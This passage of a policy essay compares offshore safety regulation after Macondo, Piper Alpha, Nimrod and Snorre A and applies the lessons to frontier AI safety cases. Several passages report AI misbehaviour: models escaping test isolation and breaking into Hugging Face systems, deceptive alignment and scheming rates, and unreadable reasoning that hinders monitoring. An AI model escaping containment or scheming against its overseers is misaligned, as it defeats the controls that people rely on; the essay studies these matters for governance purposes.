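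Defenders of fixed rules can point out that the companies also broke existing rules. A federal panel found that BP, Transocean and their cement contractor, Halliburton, had violated several offshore safety regulations, according to the Department of the Interior's *Gulf Coast Oil Spill Investigation Report*. But one of those regulations set a goal, requiring companies to take the necessary precautions to keep a well under control at all times. Showing that a company has missed this goal is much easier after a blowout than before one.

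Macondo therefore reflects badly on the American system, but it is not strong evidence against fixed rules in general, because no fixed rule covered the decisions that mattered most. The National Commission concluded in its report to the President (2011) that MMS had left many critical aspects of drilling for the industry to decide without review. It is harder to explain why the agency had not written the rules.

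### A regulator with two jobs

MMS also leased the seabed and collected the revenue. In 2010 it was collecting $13 billion a year, 95 per cent of the Interior Department's revenue, while its offshore programme had about 900 staff, according to the Institute for Environmental Diplomacy & Security (2021). Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reported the Commission's conclusion that MMS had a built-in incentive to promote drilling, which conflicted with its duty to make drilling safe. The Commission also found that the agency lacked resources and technical expertise.

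The Gulf of Mexico office had about 55 inspectors for roughly 3,000 facilities. Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010) reports that a Commission staff paper criticised out-of-date training and closeness to the industry, and that William Reilly, one of the Commission's chairmen, said regulators and inspectors had "failed utterly to keep abreast" of deepwater technology. However, the Chief Counsel's team looked for signs that ethical lapses at MMS had contributed to the blowout and found none. A shortage of knowledge seems to have done more harm than corruption. The Commission also blamed Congress and successive presidents for failing to overcome the industry's resistance to stronger oversight.

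These findings bear on *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011), in which Rena Steinzor, an American law professor, opposed bringing the British safety case to the United States. She argued that safety cases depend on detailed exchanges between company and regulator, mostly out of public view, so the regulator needs enough staff, skill and independence to reject a bad argument. In her view, the American regulator had too little of each. If it adopted safety cases anyway, companies would in effect regulate themselves, and outsiders would find it harder to notice.

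Her premise about MMS was sound. But an agency that cannot judge a safety case may not be able to write good rules either, and MMS had not written the rules that mattered at Macondo. The Commission drew a different conclusion from the same facts and recommended both stronger fixed standards and a risk-based approach similar to the North Sea safety case, under an independent and better-funded regulator.

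Steinzor's argument is strongest on how each system fails when the regulator is weak. A weak regulator can at least establish whether a company ran a required test on time, but it may establish nothing from a 600-page safety case. A government that doubts it can build a strong regulator therefore has good reason to start with some fixed rules, even though they will have gaps.

### The mixed system since 2010

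The Interior Department began to break up MMS within a month of the blowout. The department's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report* records the order of 19 May 2010, which moved revenue collection to a separate office and divided the rest between a bureau for leasing and a bureau for safety, now BSEE.

In October 2010 the department issued two rules of different kinds. The first was mostly prescriptive. It required operators to run a negative pressure test, have a professional engineer certify the casing and cement design, and have an independent third party confirm that the blowout preventer could cut the drillpipe. The second required each operator to run a safety and environmental management system (SEMS), which had been voluntary until then. SEMS is close to Norwegian internal control. A company has to analyse its hazards, maintain its equipment, and assess the risks of a change before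 making it. A 2013 revision gave every worker the authority to stop dangerous work and brought in accredited outside auditors.

The present rule on the negative pressure test combines the two approaches. Under *30 CFR Part 250*, issued by the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the operator writes the test procedure and pass criteria and submits them for approval before drilling. Any later change also needs approval. The operator must immediately investigate any pressure build-up or flow as a possible failure. If the test has failed, the operator must tell BSEE and get its corrective plan approved before testing again. The company still supplies most of the engineering knowledge, but its crew can no longer decide what counts as a pass after seeing the result.

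BSEE's 2016 well control rule drew on several investigations of the disaster, which *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* lists. The rule tightened the requirements for blowout preventers, added the minimum gap between mud pressure and fracture pressure, and planned for BSEE-approved outside organisations to verify the equipment.

The Independent Petroleum Association of America and other trade groups complained that many of the proposed requirements would increase risk (IPAA, 2016). Companies had an obvious financial interest in saying so, but a fixed rule can increase risk. If a fixed pressure margin forces a crew to set casing earlier than planned, the crew uses up one of the few casing sizes that will fit and may have fewer options deeper in the well.

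In 2019 BSEE relaxed the rule by dropping its plan to approve the verifying organisations and relying instead on independent third parties that operators choose. In 2023 it tightened the rule. Operators now have to send data on equipment failures directly to BSEE, and they must start analysing a failure within 90 days, down from 120. Each revision came under a different president, which weakens the claim that fixed rules give companies certainty.

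The resulting US system has more fixed rules than Norway's and more self-management than the United States had before the Macondo blowout. It fills the gaps that the blowout exposed. Its ability to catch the next unfamiliar hazard depends more on Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS) and the people who check them than on the new numerical requirements.

### Hazard levels and resident examiners for AI

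Some people want to regulate frontier AI with government standards and direct inspection. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal for federal oversight in the United States, describes this approach in detail. It objects that companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough.

The proposal would have federal agencies, including the standards institute NIST and the Energy Department's national laboratories, define a scale of AI hazard levels within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would have required safeguards. It is modeled on the government's categories for nuclear facilities and its biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to facilities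 and models, and review the safeguards as developers build each model. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks in AI for high-risk military and intelligence work could face penalties.

Others agree that the government should set the standards. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed mandatory standards with continuous independent testing, as Stiffler (2026) reports in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*. A coalition has also asked the Senate for binding standards that companies do not write themselves, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

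Resident examiners would fix one weakness of MMS, whose inspectors visited rigs but did not stay on them. An examiner who works in the company's building can talk to engineers and may hear about a problem that never reaches the safety documents. The risk is that examiners become too friendly with the company or know less than the people they examine. The government would also have to pay for many specialists who could earn more working for the companies.

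The hazard scale is harder to get right. A laboratory usually knows which microbe it has and is reasonably familiar with its dangers, but a developer has to test a model to find out what it can do, and more training or new tools can change the answer. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on an OpenAI proposal for federal rules, warned that the proposal's main evaluations and audits relied on methods that do not yet exist, including ways to measure loss of control. Six months is a short time to develop them. A scale that covers three kinds of danger would also tend to give a low rating to a model that is dangerous in a fourth way, repeating the problem at Macondo, where inspectors had no rule for the test that mattered.

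### Greenblatt's objection to AI safety cases

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has a similar worry to Leveson's about AI. He thinks that writing a safety case would have "bad epistemic effects on researchers", because they would have to argue that their model is safe. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), he predicts that pressure for safety cases will mostly produce bad ones, and that employees will be less likely to look for evidence of risk. He also doubts that outsiders would react strongly if a company's safety case were reported to be poor.

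Greenblatt wants companies to publish risk reports that set out how dangerous a model might be, including the evidence that it is dangerous. He still sees a use for safety cases. He thinks a developer should admit when it can no longer make a convincing one, and could include an attempt in the risk report for others to criticise. Haddon-Cave's inquiry had similarly recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases".

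A reader of the Redwood Research blog replied that the document's name will make little difference, since a researcher who won't write about extreme dangers in a safety case probably won't in a risk report either. Neither side has experimental evidence. Greenblatt is probably right that the question people set out to answer affects what they look for. But the developer also writes the risk report, so his proposal reduces one kind of bias without removing the company's interest in a reassuring answer. It also gives inspectors no fixed rules to enforce.

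### How quickly would the rules date?

The usual objection to fixed AI rules is that the technology will change faster than they can. Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, argued that traditional standards work well in conservative fields, where committees have time to learn from earlier systems, but are likely to work less well where innovation outpaces experience. He considered safety cases a plausible alternative there. Wilkinson makes the same argument about the North Sea, where he believes rule-writers could never have kept up.

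The main American well control rule came out six years after Macondo, and drilling technology changes much more slowly than AI. A frontier AI rule that took six years would apply to models several generations newer than the ones its drafters had studied. Even the developers' own proposals provide for frequent revision. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for agreed safeguards now and stronger rules as capabilities develop.

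But some rules would go out of date faster than others. According to the same OpenAI document, during internal cybersecurity tests the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A regulator could require developers to run the most dangerous tests on machines with no physical connection to the internet, and an examiner could check the cables. Perhaps no one would have written this rule before the incident, but it would need little revision for the next model. A list of test scores at which a model counts as dangerous might be out of date within months.

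## The case for a written argument that others must challenge

Internal control depends on a company looking hard for its own hazards, and fixed rules cover only the hazards their writers thought of. Many safety engineers prefer a third arrangement, in which the company writes down why its operation is safe and other people try to prove it wrong. They think the document is useful only if the company starts it during design, keeps it up to date and gives it to reviewers with no stake in the outcome. Britain has regulated offshore platforms this way since the 1990s, in response to the deadliest accident in the industry's history.

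### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, a maintenance crew removed a relief valve from the pipework of a spare pump and loosely fitted a blank plate in its place. The job was unfinished when the shift ended, so the supervisor suspended the work permit and returned it to the control room without telling the operations staff. A second permit covered repairs to the pump itself, and neither permit mentioned the other. When the main pump failed later, the control room staff knew only about the repairs, and they had the spare started. Propane and other light hydrocarbons leaked at the plate and exploded. Little physical evidence survived, but the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), which summarises the public inquiry, gives this as the most likely sequence.

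The fire pumps were on manual control because divers were in the water, and nobody could reach the pumps after the explosion. Neighbouring platforms kept feeding oil and gas into the shared pipelines for 30 to 60 minutes. Many of the crew gathered in the living quarters, as trained, and 81 died there from smoke while waiting for instructions. The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha* records that 61 of the 226 people on board survived. Two rescuers also died.

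Someone at Occidental, the operator, knew about nearly every hazard involved. The maintenance supervisor knew that the valve was missing. Tests in May had found that about half the sprinkler heads in the worst-hit module were blocked. About a year before the explosion, an engineering report had warned that a large gas fire could make it hard to evacuate the platform, and managers had judged such a fire unlikely. The company had also pleaded guilty over a worker's death to which a fault in the permit system had contributed, but it had not substantially improved the system afterwards.

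Government inspectors had visited the platform regularly and found faults, and the government had successfully prosecuted Occidental for some of them. In the parliamentary debate on the inquiry's report (Hansard, 1990), the two main parties disagreed about what this meant. John Wakeham, the energy secretary, said the inquiry had not questioned whether the inspections worked in their own terms, only whether inspectors looked enough at how the company managed safety. Frank Dobson, for the opposition, said that eight full-time field inspectors had covered 217 installations, and quoted the report's description of them as "inadequately trained, guided and led". Eight inspectors could not have done the job well, but more of them would not necessarily have helped, since the fatal plate was in place for less than a day.

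### Lord Cullen's remedy

Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the inquiry, had expected it to be about hardware. He told a conference in 2013 that he soon found the management of safety "running through everything", according to Flight Safety Australia's *Fire and fury*. His November 1990 report made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all.

Cullen's main recommendation was that every operator should assess its installation systematically and present the results to the regulator as a safety case. He also wanted new regulations that mostly set goals, as a government committee had recommended ten years earlier. He expected some detailed rules to remain, and Wilkinson notes that both Britain and Australia have kept a mixture of the two. Responsibility for offshore safety moved from the Department of Energy to HSE, the present regulator.

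Companies that ran dangerous chemical plants onshore already had to send HSE safety reports. In the conference paper *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, Tony Barrell (1992), who ran HSE's new offshore division, explained that an onshore report only had to give certain information, whereas an offshore safety case had to demonstrate that the arrangements were adequate. He argued that it would make no sense to demand a demonstration and then not decide whether it had succeeded. He also thought that writing the case would teach managers about their own risks, and that this mattered at least as much as helping the regulator.

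To review the safety cases, Barrell's division grew from about 100 staff in April 1991 to 226 a year later, and it aimed for about 400 by 1994. The government planned to raise the division's budget from £13 million to £35 million over four years. Parliament also made it unlawful to dismiss offshore safety representatives for doing their job, since a company that punishes people for raising problems will hear about fewer of them.

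### What an offshore safety case must show

The current law is *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. A safety case must demonstrate that the operator has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, has assessed the likelihood and consequences of each accident, and has taken or will take suitable measures to control the risks. It must also show that the company's management system is adequate and covers contractors, and that someone sufficiently independent of the system audits it.

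The regulations allow for some gaps in the list of hazards because they require only what the operator could reasonably be expected to address at the time. A reviewer can judge how well the operator searched for hazards and name any it missed, but a reviewer who also fails to think of a hazard will accept the case.

The challenge comes at several stages in the life of a platform:

| When | What the operator does | Who can challenge it |
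|---|---|---|
| Before it commits to a design | Sends the regulator a design notification | The regulator, whose comments the operator must take into account |
| Before the design is complete | Sets up a scheme for checking critical equipment | An independent verifier |
| At least six months before operation | Submits the safety case | The regulator, which must accept it before work starts |
| Usually 21 days before drilling or other work on a well | Sends a notification with a risk assessment | An independent well examiner and the regulator |
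| At least every five years | Reviews the whole safety case | The regulator, which receives a summary |

Acceptance means the regulator has found the demonstration adequate, which is more than a Norwegian consent means, but it does not make the state responsible for the platform. While assessing a case, inspectors raise issues that the company must answer, and HSE's *Framework Diagram* tells them to consider delaying the decision if an answer is late or inadequate. The regulator can later demand revisions and, if they are unacceptable, suspend the case, which shuts the installation down. The operator commits an offence if it does not follow the safety procedures in its own case, unless following them would have been unsafe and there was no time to revise the case.

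### Checking the equipment as well as the argument

A regulator can't tell from reading a safety case whether the fire pumps start. The operator must therefore list the equipment whose failure could cause a major accident, and the equipment meant to prevent one or limit the harm, and have a verifier examine it. The verifier tests equipment, inspects work in progress and reports any faults. Nobody may verify anything they have been responsible for. The operator must record any doubts the verifier has about the list of critical equipment or the scheme for checking it, and what it did about each report.

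On Piper Alpha, a verifier would probably have found the blocked sprinklers. Occidental already knew about them but was behind schedule on repairs, and a written report from an outsider would have made the delay harder to ignore. A verifier would have been much less likely to find the missing valve, because that problem arose from how two shifts communicated on one day.

The verifier is not fully independent, because the operator chooses and presumably pays it. Only the regulator can shut the installation down. The arrangement works best when the verifier's doubts reach a regulator willing to act on them.

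A similar system covers wells. An independent examiner studies the design before the operator adopts it. If the plan changes materially, the operator must consult the examiner and send the regulator the examiner's report on the change. The operator may not start the work if the regulator objects. If this system had applied at Macondo, at least one person outside the project would have had to look at BP's late changes. That person might still have missed the danger, but would not have been under pressure to finish the well.

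### How well has it worked?

Early evidence was encouraging but subjective. For *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), HSE hired researchers at Aberdeen University to interview managers at 21 companies. Most supported the idea of safety cases. Nine companies said that the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten of the other twelve gave more credit to Cullen's report. Some managers said that calculating risks had revealed ones they had not known about, which is the most important benefit here. Workers said they felt more confident.

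HSE also reported "evidence of a substantial reduction in risk", but it based this on risk figures in a limited number of safety cases, so it was judging whether companies had become safer partly from their own calculations. By the end of 1995 the industry would have spent an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion on complying. Managers complained about bureaucracy, and many companies lacked the expertise to calculate the risks, so they had outside contractors do it. The technical nature of the work also made it harder for the crew to take part.

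As of 2011, British waters still had about 70 major or significant oil and gas leaks a year. Steve Walker, the head of HSE's offshore division, blamed familiar causes such as corrosion that companies should have expected and people cutting into the wrong pipe, according to Claims Journal's *Learn Safety Lessons, Regulators Tell Oil Firms*. The companies responsible presumably had safety cases that covered corrosion and that the regulator had accepted. Those cases may well have been sound arguments that the work on deck did not match.

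Australia adopted a similar regime. In August 2009 a well in the Montara field, in the Timor Sea, blew out and leaked for more than ten weeks, though nobody died. The government's inquiry found that the operator, a subsidiary of Thailand's PTT, had not properly tested the barriers in the well. The national safety regulator accepted safety cases for offshore facilities, but a Northern Territory authority oversaw the integrity of wells, and the inquiry found that it had approved the operator's plans with too little scrutiny. Montara is therefore only weak evidence against safety cases, but it does show that reviewing one part of an operation well gives little protection if another body is responsible for reviewing the dangerous decision and does it poorly.

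### Nimrod: a safety case that listed the fatal hazard

The loss of the Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 is much stronger evidence that a safety case can fail. Fuel probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a duct carrying air hot enough to ignite it, in a bay with no fire suppression. This hazard resulted from three changes by the manufacturer, which fitted the duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979, and added permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989.

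BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases of the safety case, and the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft wrote the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

The review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes what went wrong. BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and H73, the risk of fire from the hot duct, was both. BAE deliberately did not tell its customer at the handover meetings how much it had left unfinished. QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team then dealt with the outstanding hazards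 itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

The safety case had therefore listed the fire hazard. Someone might have saved the aircraft by reading the entry, going to look at the bay and asking what would happen if fuel leaked there. A longer list would not have saved it. QinetiQ, a separate company, held the title of independent adviser but contributed almost nothing because its staff did not do the reading.

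According to the review, so many people let this through mainly because they assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. This is confirmation bias. An engineer who already believes the aircraft is safe sees an open hazard as unfinished paperwork, and a fuel leak that doesn't catch fire as further proof of safety.

Thirty good years are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a design flaw gives a fleet a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophic fire each year. The chance of 30 years without one is

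0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

so a fleet with this serious flaw would more often than not have a clean record. The Nimrod's record was worth even less, because the refuelling equipment was newer than the aircraft and the RAF had been flying it harder since the late 1990s. In 2004 a hot-air duct on another Nimrod ruptured, which the review says should have been a "wake up call".

Confirmation bias is only part of the explanation. BAE's concealment was deliberate, and budget cuts and reorganisation distracted the ministry. But the belief that the aircraft was safe made both the concealment and the distraction easier to tolerate.

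Haddon-Cave, who led the review, concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the loss. The technical paper *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) cites this conclusion in support of safety cases, provided companies use them well. The conclusion is plausible, given that H73 was already on the list. It is also convenient for defenders of the method, who can blame any failed case on poor preparation. If competent organisations often prepare safety cases badly, that counts against the method too.

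### Haddon-Cave's remedies

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, listed a dozen faults common in military safety cases. Writers gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, described old aircraft as they were designed, not as they now were, and padded documents to justify their invoices. Cullen had heard similar complaints earlier, when he investigated the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. One witness told him that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

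Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable and wanted to keep them, but to change who wrote them and how. He proposed that the armed forces and their regulator write them instead of the manufacturer, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft. At RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, very few people had known the safety case existed. Each type of aircraft would have one short document for its whole life, backed by a single register of risks. He chose the name "risk case" to stress that the document was for managing risk, not assuming safety. The ministry later considered and rejected risk cases.

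He also passed on advice from Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York. Kelly said a good safety case takes skill in both building the argument and attacking its assumptions, and he thought the second skill was too often missing. Kelly also warned against the "apologetic" safety case, written to explain away a fault because redesigning the system would cost too much.

Haddon-Cave's proposals deal better with ignorance of how an aircraft is used day to day than with self-interest. Mechanics know where the leaks are, but a military unit that needs its aircraft in the air also has reasons to call a risk tolerable. He proposed that the regulator own the risk case partly for this reason. Frontier AI developers already write their safety cases in-house, so they partly avoid the manufacturer's ignorance of daily use, but they have a stronger commercial interest than an air force in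 concluding that their systems are safe.

### Have AI safety cases borrowed only the name?

The most detailed criticism of AI safety cases from within the safety engineering profession also comes from Kelly's university. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan (March 2026), starts from AI researchers' reason for using safety cases, which is that aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries use them. That reason holds only if AI developers also adopt the methods that make safety cases useful in those industries, and the York group thinks they mostly have not.

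Its main complaint is that most of the AI work concentrates on the decision to release a finished model. In established industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the system and maintain it until the system is scrapped. When the case concentrates on release, it amounts to saying that the model is safe because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. Feakins and his co-authors contrast this with aircraft engines. Engineers do test an engine, for example against bird strikes, but successful test flights alone would not be enough, and the case for its safety rests largely on decisions they made throughout its design.

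The York paper also finds the search for hazards too limited. Safety engineers define the system and its setting, then identify what could cause harm, and only then choose their tests. Much of the AI literature starts from a few dangerous abilities and a threshold for catastrophe. One influential framework, for example, counts only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars. A model might learn a goal slightly different from the one its developer intended. The paper asks who decides whether that is a hazard from the start or only once someone can foresee thousands of deaths, and notes that the answer matters to any regulator who will have to judge the result.

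Some of the AI templates also place evidence under a claim without an argument connecting them. If a model fails to carry out a cyberattack in a test, for instance, that result does not by itself show that the model poses no risk of a new kind of attack. Someone has to explain why the test was hard enough and why the result should hold for other attacks. Without that explanation, a reviewer can challenge only the test score.

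### A worked case for two AI hazards

Feakins, Habli and Morgan sketch a safety case for a frontier model to show what they would do instead. They use Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which a top claim branches into smaller claims, each supported by evidence. The top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The two hazardous events below it are the model helping someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developers want during training and testing but pursues different aims when it can.

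For each event, the argument covers development, deployment and the period after deployment. The evidence comes from published research, including work on filtering dangerous material out of training data, monitoring for deceptive alignment, and blocking attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

The accompanying account of CBRN risk works through the steps:

1. The model has dangerous knowledge because its training data covers relevant topics. The developer can filter the data, but there is too much of it to remove everything.
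2. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests. This training is imperfect.
3. To reduce the remaining risk, the developer adds deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers.
4. Some risk is left, along with a side effect, since training on human feedback can make a model more inclined to flatter its users. A named person decides whether to accept both, and the developer records the decision.

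The same reasoning applies to deception. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that deliberative alignment cut scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. The York group would treat the remaining scheming as a risk that someone must accept or reduce further.

The record lets a reviewer challenge the developer by asking why it stopped filtering where it did, who accepted the remaining risk and on what grounds. These questions don't arise if the safety case contains only final test scores. The argument for starting early is especially strong for deceptive alignment, because a deceptive model would try to pass the tests at release.

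The sketch does less to address the paper's other criticism, because it starts with two hazards that AI researchers have discussed for years and does not show how a developer would find others. Haddon-Cave could also object to its notation. He had seen such diagrams grow yards long, and he warned that a diagram whose top claim is that the system is safe can become self-fulfilling. The sketch's claim, "Does not lead to catastrophic impact", is of this kind.

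The usual measure of risk, probability multiplied by severity, is also hard to apply to human extinction. If the severity of extinction counts as infinite, the risk is infinite at any probability above zero, and halving the probability does not reduce it. The York paper suggests using the British principle that a company must reduce risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. But no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm, so a developer would first have to put a finite value on catastrophe, which is as much a political question as a technical one.

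### The reply from AI researchers

AI researchers can fairly answer that their early papers were meant as sketches. Buhl and colleagues discuss what still has to happen before safety cases can substantially inform decisions, and briefly cover the stages before and after release. Other researchers deliberately covered only release decisions and said their framework could be adapted to training decisions. The York group itself credits the AI work with rigorous evaluation methods.

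A better reply is that AI developers rely on tests because they have little else. An engineer can explain why a turbine blade of a given alloy will survive a given load, but nobody can yet explain in the same way why a given training method will produce an honest model. The York paper concedes that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not work on frontier models, and much of its own evidence about development comes from tests. For example, the fall in scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent was measured by testing trained models. A developer could document every choice it made during training and still need such tests to show that the choices worked.

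This reply explains why AI safety cases depend so much on testing, but it doesn't justify starting them late. Some choices are expensive to reverse once a model exists. The York paper gives the example of a design that lets a model reason in a form people can't read, which may improve its performance but makes it harder to monitor. Tests at release could reveal this problem, but by then the developer has paid for the training and has a strong incentive to find the result acceptable. A British oil company, by contrast, has to tell the regulator about its design while it can still change the design.

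## The Snorre A blowout of 2004

On the evening of 28 November 2004, gas from a damaged well broke through the seabed beneath Snorre A, a Norwegian oil platform with 216 people on board. The gas did not ignite, and nobody was hurt. Statoil, now called Equinor, operated the platform under internal control, so its own staff had planned the work on the well, assessed the risks and approved the plan. They also had records showing that the well was weak. The accident is therefore a good test of whether an operator's own safety process catches a hazard missing from the plan.

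PSA and Statoil both investigated the blowout. Statoil then asked Schiefloe and colleagues, from a research unit linked with the university NTNU, to study the underlying causes. *Deepwater Horizon-ulykken* (2011), a study of the Macondo disaster by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, summarises these findings in an annex. IRIS, another Norwegian institute, reviewed them for Statoil after a later incident (IRIS, 2011).

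### A damaged well and three operators

Steel tethers hold the floating platform Snorre A to the seabed about 350 metres below. About 40 wells start from a single steel frame beneath it. In 1995 Saga Petroleum, the first operator, drilled the well P-31A as a branch of an older one, and damaged it while doing so. *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery* (Wackers and Coeckelbergh, 2008) describes the damage. Cement hardened too early and trapped a length of pipe inside the casing, and the crew wore the casing by up to 40 per cent while milling the pipe out. Later, a cleaning tool stayed in one place at 1,561 metres during maintenance on deck, and its high-pressure jets cut holes in the casing.

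Saga left the casing in place and covered the holes by sliding a narrower pipe, called a scab liner, inside it. The liner was about 2.5 kilometres long. The section then passed a pressure test at 255 bar, below its original rating of 345 bar. (One bar is roughly atmospheric pressure at sea level.) From 1996 the well mostly carried gas down into the reservoir to maintain pressure and push more oil towards other wells.

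Norsk Hydro, the second operator, found extensive corrosion and a leak in 2001 and added another repair. When Statoil later tested the well again, the pressure reached 194 bar and then dropped to 94, a sign that the casing had burst. Statoil set a plug just above the reservoir, filled the well with salt water and shut it in, without working out where the leak was or how bad it was. The SINTEF annex dates this test to December 2003, while SINTEF's *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations* puts it in January 2003, and Wackers and Coeckelbergh give both dates. December is more likely because Statoil shut the well in that month.

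The reservoir pressure was up to 325 bar, but after the failed test the casing could be relied on to hold only 94 bar. The difference is harmless while a heavy fluid fills the well, but if gas replaces the fluid, the column weighs very little and most of the reservoir's pressure reaches the upper casing.

Snorre A changed hands twice during this period. Norsk Hydro and Statoil bought Saga and split its assets, and Hydro took over the platform in January 2000. Statoil took over in January 2003 and, according to Wackers and Coeckelbergh, accepted the platform without an independent review of its technical condition. The two companies had agreed that Statoil would bear any rise in operating costs above Hydro's level, but they dropped the agreement after a year of disputes.

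With each takeover, the people on Snorre A had to learn new procedures and find new experts to call. After the second, many of them wanted to "be left alone", and SINTEF reports that Statoil largely respected that wish. The well's records had also moved offices twice. Some existed only on paper, others were in separate databases, and Statoil's own investigators thought some had probably disappeared.

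### A plan that kept the reservoir closed

In 2004 Statoil wanted to reuse P-31A's slot in the seabed frame by permanently plugging the bottom of the well and drilling a new branch from higher up. To do that, the crew had to pull out the upper part of the liner, which would uncover the holes.

The planning team knew about the well's problems. Someone had presented them early in the planning, and in September, according to IRIS, the team decided to keep the reservoir closed because the well was in poor condition. Under that plan, pulling the liner was reasonably safe because the plug would stay in place and the damaged casing would never be exposed to the reservoir's full pressure.

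Two later proposals undid this. The reservoir specialists wanted the bottom section filled with cement so that oil and gas could not flow through the old pipe between zones of the reservoir. To get the cement there, the crew had to perforate the plugged section. Then the operator of the perforating tool, which hangs on a long wire, suggested making the holes before the crew pulled the liner, because the liner would help guide the tool into the narrow pipe below.

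Wackers and Coeckelbergh say that a planning meeting accepted both changes on 2 November. IRIS dates the change to October and says that the team chose to perforate early in order to save time. It adds that members of the team disagreed about these decisions. The final programme had six steps:

1. Perforate the pipe at the bottom of the well.
2. Replace the salt water with oil-based mud.
3. Cut and pull the production tubing.
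4. Cut and pull the liner.
5. Cement the reservoir section.
6. Cut and pull the damaged casing.

The reservoir would be open from the first step until the fifth, and the crew would uncover the holes in the fourth. Each proposal was sensible for the task its author had in mind. The danger came from the order of the steps, and nobody reviewed the whole sequence to check what would contain the gas at each step.

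Statoil had planned a review in which colleagues with similar expertise would go through the risks of the whole programme. The team held its last planning meeting on 11 November and postponed the review to 19 November. SINTEF mentions that the review clashed with other meetings and that participants then gave it a lower priority. Managers signed the programme on 15 November. The rig finished its previous job two days early, the crew moved it to P-31A on 16 November, and work began on 19 November, the new date for the review, which Statoil cancelled.

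The job was also the first on Snorre A for Odfjell, the new drilling contractor, which took over in the summer of 2004 according to SINTEF and on 20 October according to IRIS. Most of the drilling crew stayed on and changed employer. But Odfjell had not attended the meetings where Statoil's team planned the job, and the offshore crew, some of whom remembered the 1995 accident with the cleaning tool, had little say in the plan.

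### Nine days of warnings

On 21 November the well released some gas and diesel, and people involved classed the incident as "red". Onshore managers challenged the rating and the company at first lowered it, but its own investigators later recommended raising it again.

Two days later the drilling supervisor e-mailed the head of drilling operations and the engineer who had written the programme to ask whether the crew needed an exemption from the rules. The liner was an unusual width, so some of the blowout preventer's closing devices would be unable to shut while it passed through. The engineer replied that the crew did not need an exemption because they were not working in an open hole, that is, in contact with bare rock. This was wrong: the crew had already perforated the bottom pipe, so the well was open to the reservoir.

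The crew began pulling the liner on 27 November. It fitted closely inside the casing, so it drew gas up from below like the piston of a syringe. Drillers call this familiar effect swabbing. The crew noticed it that evening and decided to pull slowly and check the well regularly. By then about two cubic metres of gas had entered. When the crew tried to flush the gas out, a leak at the top of the liner kept the mud from circulating normally.

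The well seemed stable when the crew checked it again, so at five the next morning they pulled the top of the liner through the blowout preventer. The preventer could then no longer grip or cut the pipe. A separate safety valve was also unusable because part of the drilling machine was in the way. The only device that could still close was a rubber ring that squeezes shut around whatever is in the hole.

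Later that morning the well lost about 31 cubic metres of mud. In the afternoon the crew saw fluid flowing in and closed the rubber ring. Pressure built up beneath it, and gas escaped through the old holes at 1,561 metres and a damaged spot in the next casing at 510 metres, then passed through the rock to the seabed. Gas expands as the pressure on it falls. According to Lindberg's *Blowout on Snorre A*, a history for the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, two cubic metres of gas in this field's reservoir become about 20 at the seabed and 200 in the open air.

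### The rescue

The first gas alarm went off at about 19:15 that evening, when gas was detected in the cooling water of a compressor. At 19:42 instruments measured gas at 60 per cent of the lowest concentration that can explode. Helicopters took 141 people to neighbouring platforms between 20:58 and 22:05. At about 21:20 people saw the sea "boiling" with gas under the platform, and the crew triggered the main emergency shutdown.

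The shutdown cut the platform's power from 82 megawatts to the 4 that the emergency generator could supply. This removed many possible ignition sources, but it left the crew without enough power to run the heavy mud pumps properly, and pumping mud was their only way to stop the flow. They also needed main power to put out the flare, which was still burning above the gas.

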